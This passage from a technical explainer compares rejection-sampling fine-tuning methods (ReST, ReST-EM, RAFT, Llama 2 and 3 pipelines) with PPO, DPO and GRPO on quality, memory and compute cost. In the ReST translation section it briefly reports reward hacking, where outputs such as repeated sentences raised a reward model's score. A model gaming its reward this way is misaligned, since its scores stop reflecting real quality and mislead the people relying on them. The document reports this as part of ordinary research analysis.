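Both results support Meta's decision to sample from its 70B model. Neither experiment measured whether the smaller models learned to state facts they did not know, so the risk of confident errors is still unknown.

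### What ReST gained in translation

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation, scoring outputs with Metric X, a model that estimates translation quality without a human reference. For German to English, each Grow step sampled 100 candidate translations per sentence from the policy at a temperature of 0.8. Supervised training on human translations alone gave an average reward of 70.9 out of 100.

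| Method | Average reward | Sampled translations |
|---|---|---|
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

ReST's score of 83.1 came from more samples than PPO used, so the version with one Grow step is a better comparison. That version scored 6.2 points higher than PPO while using two thirds as many samples. Its gain over the unfiltered version also shows that selection produced most of the improvement. PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. The drop suggests reward hacking.

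Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6 and preferred every version of ReST to supervised training, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded from the human scores that one Grow step was best, even though a second raised the reward further. They attribute the difference to the reward model becoming less reliable as the policy moved away from the translations it was trained on. In some cases, repeating a sentence raised the reward model's score.

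*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* proposed retraining the reward model between Grow steps on human judgements of the latest outputs, but left this for future work. Meta had already used this procedure for Llama 2-Chat, released a month earlier. Human and automatic scores disagreed in the ReST experiments, which supports Meta's repeated collection of preferences.

The type of threshold mattered less than its strictness. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried keeping a fixed percentage of the candidates for each sentence, to keep hard sentences in the data. Results were similar to those with a single threshold, and improved little once the rule kept only the top tenth. With 100 candidates, the top tenth is ten examples per sentence, whereas best-of-K keeps one. The original fine-tuning loss also earned higher rewards than several more elaborate reinforcement-learning losses,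 though one with a KL penalty did well with human raters.

### What repetition added in ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. On MATH, the larger model reached about 41% after two iterations and 41.9% after three. To test whether repetition was necessary, they also ran a single iteration with three times as many sampled solutions, and that model reached 40.3%.

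The extra samples therefore helped more when an improved model generated them, but the gap of 1.6 points is small. If the researchers used the full MATH test set of 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Results also vary between training runs, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat them. In another test, accuracy dipped slightly when they doubled the number of training questions from 2,000 to 4,000, and they attribute the dip to this variation.

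The first iteration brought most of the gain on programming, and the second made results worse on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate programming test. Performance on the training problems kept rising, so the model probably overfit to a small set of problems. Meta had far more prompts and collected new ones between versions, which should have reduced this risk.

The most relevant comparison for Llama 2-Chat is which checkpoint each iteration starts from. When Singh and colleagues continued from the previous iteration, as in ReST, the model did about as well on APPS as when they restarted from the pretrained model, but substantially worse on HumanEval. Restarting gives a model less opportunity to learn behaviors that help only on the training task. Meta probably restarted too, and this result gives one reason that could have been a good choice, although Meta did not explain its decision.

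ReST-EM did not reduce the range of problems the larger model could solve. After training, the model was more likely to find at least one right solution at every number of attempts tested. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts gave an accuracy of 48.82%, compared with 44.02% for the pretrained model. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, measured a narrowing on mathematics over nine iterations. Singh and colleagues used fewer iterations, restarted training at each iteration and kept up to ten solutions per problem, and any of these could explain the difference.

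Singh and colleagues also compared training on human-written and model-written solutions to the same 5,000 or so mathematics questions, with one solution per question. The model-written solutions produced a better model. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because those solutions are closer to what the model already tends to write.

### Where Llama 2-Chat fits

The table compares the main versions of each method. The entry for Llama 2-Chat's starting checkpoint is an inference from incomplete evidence.

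| Method | What it keeps | Starting checkpoint | Reuse of data | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Tree search's preferences among moves | New network each iteration | None in the batch version, all earlier data in the online version | Result of the game |
| RAFT | Best of K answers | Current model | None between iterations | Fixed reward model |
| ReST | All outputs above a rising threshold | Latest policy | Original data stays, and several Improve steps share each set of samples | Fixed reward model |
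| ReST-EM | Right answers, up to ten per problem | Pretrained model | None between iterations | Answer checks and program tests |
| Llama 2-Chat | Best of K answers | Probably the pretrained model | Samples from all earlier rounds after V3 | Reward models retrained on new human preferences |

Llama 2-Chat therefore selects answers as RAFT does, probably restarts as ReST-EM does, and eventually pools its data as online expert iteration does. It differs from the other language-model methods mainly in its steady supply of human comparisons, which let Meta update the reward models as the policy changed. This is also the hardest part to reproduce, because it took more than a million judgements, whereas a developer can run RAFT with a public dataset and one reward model.

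### Recent variants

Newer methods keep the basic cycle but change parts of it. *WHALE* (2026) shortens the cycle by training on answers that pass a check and updating the sampling model before it generates the next batch. *EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains a model to search the web, alternates reinforcement learning with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It trains the base model on samples from the current and earlier iterations, much as Meta probably did after V3.

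*Aletheia* (2026) uses RAFT to train models that judge code. Training on every correct answer led to overfitting, especially in larger models that were often right, so the researchers kept at most five per group. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a controlled comparison of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO, reports that the original recipe did not train the model to produce the token that ends an answer, and the share of validation answers cut off at the length limit rose to 36%.

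In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) sample several solutions to each programming problem and drop problems on which all the rewards are similar. For the others, they take the opening lines of the highest-scoring solution and have the model write new continuations from there, which lets it find a different ending instead of copying the original. They then train on these continuations with GRPO, which raises the probability of good ones and, unlike fine-tuning on selected answers, also lowers the probability of bad ones.

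After two iterations with Qwen3-8B, the average score over six programming tests was 65.5%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary GRPO and 50.3% before training. In a shorter experiment on one of the tests, filtering the problems and starting from good openings each raised GRPO's score of 18.0% by about one point, and together they raised it to 20.7%. Zhoubian and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the reward from a partly written program and used it to guide a tree search when answering, which raised the six-test average to 68.9%. They treated each line of code as one move, which makes the kind of search Anthony and colleagues used for Hex more practical for text.

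## What it costs compared with PPO, and what open groups chose

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is often said to need fewer resources than PPO. Whether it does depends on what you measure: GPU memory, the computation needed to generate answers, the engineering work needed to keep a run going, or the number of runs needed to find good settings. Both methods need reward models and the human comparisons used to train them, so neither saves money there.

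### Memory

PPO usually keeps four models loaded at once, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, explain in describing their open-source training library:

- the policy, which training updates
- the reference policy for the KL penalty, which stays fixed
- the reward model, which also stays fixed
- the value model, which predicts the reward an unfinished answer will earn, and which training updates along with the policy

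PPO needs a value model to determine whether an answer scored better or worse than expected. Rejection sampling doesn't need one, and it can load its models one at a time.

Updating a model takes far more memory than running it. A typical set-up needs 2 bytes per parameter to run a model and about 16 to train it, because training also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages. If every model has 70 billion parameters, the minimum requirements are:

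| Step | Models loaded | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | two in training, two fixed | 2,520 GB |
| Rejection sampling, generating answers | policy, fixed | 140 GB |
| Rejection sampling, scoring answers | reward model, fixed | 140 GB |
| Rejection sampling, fine-tuning | policy, in training | 1,120 GB |

PPO would need at least 32 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, while fine-tuning would need 14. Meta's separate reward models for helpfulness and safety would add another 140 GB to PPO's memory use, but with rejection sampling Meta could run the two models one after the other.

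For small groups, this difference can determine which method they can use. *RS-DPO* (2024), which describes a method that samples all its answers before training, reports that PPO cannot train even a seven-billion-parameter model on one or two moderate GPUs. But developers can reduce memory use by accepting slower training. Hu and colleagues list PPO at that size as feasible on four RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards, and their library can move the optimiser's data into the computer's ordinary memory.

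A smaller value model also saves memory. *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training a 405-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter value model. GRPO uses no value model. In the 70B example, the value model accounts for 1,120 of the 1,400 GB that PPO needs beyond fine-tuning, so most of the extra memory is specific to PPO rather than required by reinforcement learning in general.

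### Generating the answers

Meta reported that one PPO iteration on the 70B model took about 330 seconds on average. A run of 200 to 400 iterations therefore took about 18 to 37 hours. At 512 answers per iteration, it produced 102,400 to 204,800 answers. Rejection sampling with 10 answers per prompt (K = 10) would use that many answers on only 10,240 to 20,480 prompts.

Meta's rejection-sampling rounds were probably much larger than that. Martin said Meta sampled on its whole dataset, and the human comparisons alone eventually supplied about 1.4 million prompts. Ten answers to each would make 14 million, or 70 to 140 times as many as a PPO run produces. At PPO's pace, they would take 106 days to produce, longer than the 14 weeks Meta spent collecting comparisons. Meta must therefore have sampled faster outside PPO, used more machines, or answered only some of the prompts. It did not publish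 its sampling times.

Sampling outside PPO can be faster. Meta trained with a system that splits a model's parameters across many GPUs, which must fetch the missing parameters from one another each time the model processes text. This works well in training, where the model processes a whole answer in one pass, but generation needs a separate pass for every token. A 300-token answer therefore requires 300 rounds of fetching, which at first made generation inside Meta's PPO loop about 20 times slower.

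Meta solved the problem by gathering a full set of parameters on each machine before generation and freeing the memory afterwards. If generation took half of each 330-second iteration with this fix, an iteration without it would have lasted about 58 minutes, and 400 iterations would have taken 16 days.

In rejection sampling, the policy doesn't change while it generates answers, so a developer can load it once into software built only for generation. For Llama 3, Meta more than doubled its sampling speed with PagedAttention, a way of managing the memory that holds a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, PagedAttention lets all K answers to a prompt share the stored results for that prompt. Llama 3's fine-tuning examples averaged 536 tokens of context and 310 tokens of final answer. At those lengths, ten answers to one prompt would need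 stored results for 8,460 tokens without sharing and 3,636 with it.

Timings from Hu and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two methods. They ran PPO on 1,024 prompts with a 70B model and 32 GPUs, which took 4,489 seconds:

| Stage | Seconds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 2,253 | 50% |
| Copying new parameters to the generation software | 112 | 2% |
| Scoring and calculating probabilities | 323 | 7% |
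| Training | 1,801 | 40% |

The PPO setup reserved 16 of its 32 GPUs for generation and gave four to each of the four models, so at least half the hardware was idle in every stage. Rejection sampling could use all 32 GPUs for one stage at a time. The next table shows the estimated result, assuming that the work divides evenly, PPO sampled one answer per prompt, and fine-tuning makes two passes over the chosen answers.

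| Method | Time for 1,024 prompts | Compared with PPO | Time per sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 75 minutes | 1.0 | 4.4 seconds |
| Rejection sampling, K = 3 | 66 minutes | 0.9 | 1.3 seconds |
| Rejection sampling, K = 4 | 85 minutes | 1.1 | 1.2 seconds |
| Rejection sampling, K = 10 | 202 minutes | 2.7 | 1.2 seconds |
| Rejection sampling, K = 30 | 591 minutes | 7.9 | 1.2 seconds |

On these assumptions, each sampled answer takes about a quarter as much GPU time as in PPO, but each prompt takes more once K reaches 4. About half of the saving per answer comes from using GPUs that would sit idle in PPO, and better PPO software can also put some of that idle time to use. The Tulu 3 researchers, for example, ran generation and training at the same time, which meant training on answers from a slightly older policy.

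Meta also spread the cost of its 70B samples over every model size, whereas PPO had to generate new answers for each.

### Engineering and tuning

The stages of PPO depend on one another, so a fault in one stops the rest. The Tulu 3 researchers trained their 405B model with PPO on 256 GPUs, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Each step took about 550 seconds to generate answers, 25 to copy the parameters and 1,500 to train. Communication between machines sometimes timed out, and hardware failures forced fairly frequent restarts. The researchers ended the run after 75 steps because they ran short of computing time, although the model was still improving. In rejection sampling, the machines that generate answers can work independently, so if one fails, only the answers it was generating should be lost.

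PPO also has more settings that can go wrong. Hu and colleagues list eleven techniques for keeping it stable, such as giving the value model a higher learning rate than the policy and holding the policy fixed at the start while the value model improves. PPO estimates how much better each answer was than expected, and existing software commonly rescaled these estimates separately within each small batch. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that this made training unstable, and that rescaling over all the answers from a step worked better.

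Rejection sampling's chosen answers can be stored and reused, so trying other training settings takes little extra time. In the estimate above with K at 10, fine-tuning takes only about 4% of the total time. A first run takes as long as 2.7 PPO runs, but changing the learning rate and training again adds only 0.1 of a PPO run. If every PPO trial runs to the end, rejection sampling takes less total time from the third setting onwards. In one PPO experiment, the Tulu 3 researchers listed four KL penalties and two warm-up schedules, which make eight combinations.

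Changing the temperature or increasing K still requires new samples. The stored answers also need checking. In early rounds of Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its data, and it wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Because the dataset was fixed, Meta could find the problem before training on it, whereas with PPO a developer sees such habits only as the policy acquires them.

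### A direct comparison in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues measured cost and quality, and PPO did better on both. They started from LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples, and collected human comparisons of its answers to another 10,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model and compared several ways of using it. One, which they call expert iteration, was a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They also ran the whole experiment with language models in place of human annotators.

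The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The standard errors are about 1.7 points.

| Method | Human comparisons and judges | Simulated comparisons and judges |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, without further training | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |

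Human judges found only a small gain from rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which could have been due to chance. Choosing among several answers when the user asks a question worked much better than training on chosen answers, so fine-tuning gave the model only part of the benefit of selection.

Fine-tuning worked best with K = 16, which meant sampling 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Sampling took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, and fine-tuning took less than another hour. PPO reached its best performance after 40 to 80 steps, in less than two hours. Rejection sampling generated 320,000 answers, while PPO generated only about 20,000 to 41,000. Rejection sampling took roughly a third as much time per answer, which is close to the estimate from the OpenRLHF timings, but it took longer overall because it needed so many more answers.

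Some of PPO's advantage may come from its longer answers. They averaged 624 to 683 characters at 40 to 80 steps, compared with 458 for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 278 for SFT, and annotators preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. AlpacaFarm also tested only one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, while Meta went through four versions before adding PPO. In the RAFT experiments, which repeatedly updated the model and sampled from it again, rejection sampling did at least as well as a modest PPO set-up. AlpacaFarm is good evidence that a single round can bring too little improvement for the resources it uses, but weaker evidence about a long series of rounds.

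### Rejection sampling followed by DPO

Several groups kept rejection sampling and replaced PPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, DPO minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y_c | x)/π₀(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x)/π₀(y_r | x)]).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy and β is a constant. This is the basic reward-model loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against its value under π₀. It can therefore directly lower the probability of a bad answer.

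DPO uses much less compute and memory than PPO because it generates nothing during training and needs no value model. A developer can also calculate the reference policy's probabilities in advance, as the Tulu 3 researchers did, and then load only the policy. In their comparison, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. PPO's average score was similar but slightly lower. The researchers had not fully tuned PPO and acknowledge that more tuning or computing power might have improved its score.

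Ni, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Xwin-LM*, built an open pipeline of this kind on the pretrained Llama 2 models:

1. They fine-tuned the models on 6,206 conversations with answers from GPT-4.
2. They had GPT-4 compare about 240,000 pairs of answers and trained reward models on its choices.
3. They sampled 64 answers to each of 96,277 prompts from the 70B model, then fine-tuned all three model sizes on the highest-scoring ones.
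4. They applied DPO, with the top answer as the chosen one and a lower-ranked answer from the same 64 as the rejected one.

The reuse in the last step avoided a second round of sampling. The rejected answer worked best when its score was close to the current model's typical score, so Ni and colleagues used the 32nd-ranked answer for the 7B model and the 8th-ranked answer for the stronger 70B model.

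They had tried PPO and found it difficult to train on larger models because of its settings and computing costs. The results below are win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Size | SFT | After rejection sampling | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| 13B | 89.8% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| 70B | 92.5% | 95.8% | 96.9% |

Rejection sampling produced more of the gain than DPO at every model size. But GPT-4 also supplied the training preferences, so some of the improvement may be a closer match to GPT-4's preferences. The sampling required about 6.2 million answers, 30 to 60 times as many as one of Meta's PPO runs. In a test with the 7B model, doubling K from 32 to 64 raised the win rate by only 0.23 points.

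The models improved mainly by giving good answers more reliably. Over the whole pipeline, the 7B model's win rate rose by 7.41 points when it gave one answer but by only 1.05 when a reward model picked the best of 64. After DPO, a single answer was nearly as good as the best of 64 from the SFT model. Training thus replaced computation repeated for every question with computation done once in advance, which can justify generating millions of samples for a widely used model.

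Meta also moved to this combination. It tried PPO for Llama 3 but found that DPO required less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no figures for the comparison, but it describes reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO as less stable and harder to scale, which mattered for a model with 405 billion parameters.

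Meta kept using rejection sampling in all six rounds of Llama 3's training. In each round, it typically drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the best available chat model, fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers and other data, and then trained it with DPO on human comparisons. For some kinds of prompt, the best available model was a specialist, such as one trained mainly on code.

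Meta left rejection sampling out of training on tools such as search engines because it saw no gains on its tests. On programming tasks, the 8B and 70B models improved greatly when they learned from a larger model's output, but training the 405B model on its own output did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the generated code and kept only dialogues that passed its checks. The largest model has no stronger model to learn from, so its training depends more heavily on how well its training examples are selected.

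### Where the gains did not justify the cost

The Tulu 3 researchers tried rejection sampling and dropped it because the improvement was minimal for the computation required. They sampled several answers to each SFT prompt, had a reward model or another language model rank them together with the original answer, and kept the best. They used the remaining answers to make pairs for preference training. They published no scores or running times for these trials and left a deeper study for later, so their experience is useful but doesn't measure how rejection sampling compares with PPO.

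Their explanation is plausible because strong judges were vital, and publicly available ones were often poor at picking the best answer. Few open groups could match the human comparisons Meta used to train its reward models.

Keeping the original answer among the candidates worked much better than choosing only from new ones. This suggests that many of the original answers were better than anything the model generated, or at least better than what the judge picked. Llama 2-Chat differed because Meta's SFT model already wrote answers that were often competitive with its annotators' answers.

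The final Tulu 3 recipe used SFT, then DPO, then PPO with rewards for verifiably correct answers. The PPO stage also took a lot of compute. For the 8B model, it ran for 65 hours on eight GPUs and raised the average benchmark score from 64.4 to 64.8. It helped most with the skills it targeted, raising the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 84.3% to 87.6%. The researchers evidently considered this worth the compute, partly because a program can check such answers without a learned reward model.

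### The case for well-tuned PPO

PPO's poor results in some comparisons may reflect poor settings. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested the two methods on tasks from dialogue to programming and found that PPO won in every experiment. Three choices were especially important:

- rescaling the estimates of how much better than expected each answer was
- using large batches
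- letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy instead of staying fixed

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, their 34B model trained with PPO solved 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for the earlier 41B model AlphaCode. This result shows what PPO can achieve, but it does not isolate PPO's contribution because the two models also differ in other ways.

Xu and colleagues also identify a theoretical weakness in DPO. Suppose there are three possible answers. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 50% each and never writes y₃, and the only training example prefers y₁ to y₂. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s, so any policy that never writes y₂ can minimise it. One such policy writes y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time, although y₃ does not appear in the training data. PPO's KL penalty rules this out, because the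 penalty is infinite for an answer the reference policy never gives.

Real language models give almost every answer some small probability, so PPO's penalty discourages such answers without excluding them. The example still shows why DPO works better when its pairs resemble the policy's own output. Meta took this precaution with Llama 3 by using mainly the newest comparisons for DPO, and Ni and colleagues did something similar by matching rejected answers to the current model's level.

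These findings weaken the argument for choosing DPO over PPO, but they are less relevant to rejection sampling, which Meta has combined with each. They also confirm that PPO's advantage depends on tuning, which is one reason Ni and colleagues avoided PPO.

### RAFT against newer reinforcement-learning methods

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares rejection sampling with simpler relatives of PPO. The researchers trained two models on mathematics problems and tuned every algorithm's settings. RAFT, the rejection-sampling method, and GRPO both sampled four solutions to each of 1,024 problems per iteration. This version of RAFT trained on all the correct solutions. They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's clipping limit and its correction for changes in the policy since sampling.

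The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests. Reinforce is the basic policy-gradient algorithm, used here with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Repeated DPO on new samples | 48.8% | not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
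| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT nearly matched PPO. RAFT++ beat PPO on both models and came close to GRPO, so learning from bad answers helped surprisingly little. With the correction but no clipping limit, RAFT++ did worse than plain RAFT.

Xiong and colleagues traced much of GRPO's success to its ignoring problems for which all four sampled solutions are wrong. GRPO learns only from differences between the four rewards, so these problems have no effect. Reinforce pushes the policy away from all four solutions without giving it a better one to learn from. Removing these problems greatly improved Reinforce, while further rescaling of the rewards added little. RAFT also skips problems with no correct solution, whereas Meta kept an answer to every prompt.

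The resource comparison also changes, because GRPO avoids most of PPO's extra memory. RAFT++ samples again after every small batch of updates, so it lacks the long, separate sampling stage that made Meta's generation simple. The remaining advantage of Meta's version is its stored, reusable dataset.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid fall in RAFT++'s entropy. Loosening the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++'s later results. This pattern gives some support to Meta's decision to start with rejection sampling and apply PPO after much of the early gain had been made. But Xiong and colleagues did not test switching methods, and their rewards came from checking answers, not from a fallible reward model.
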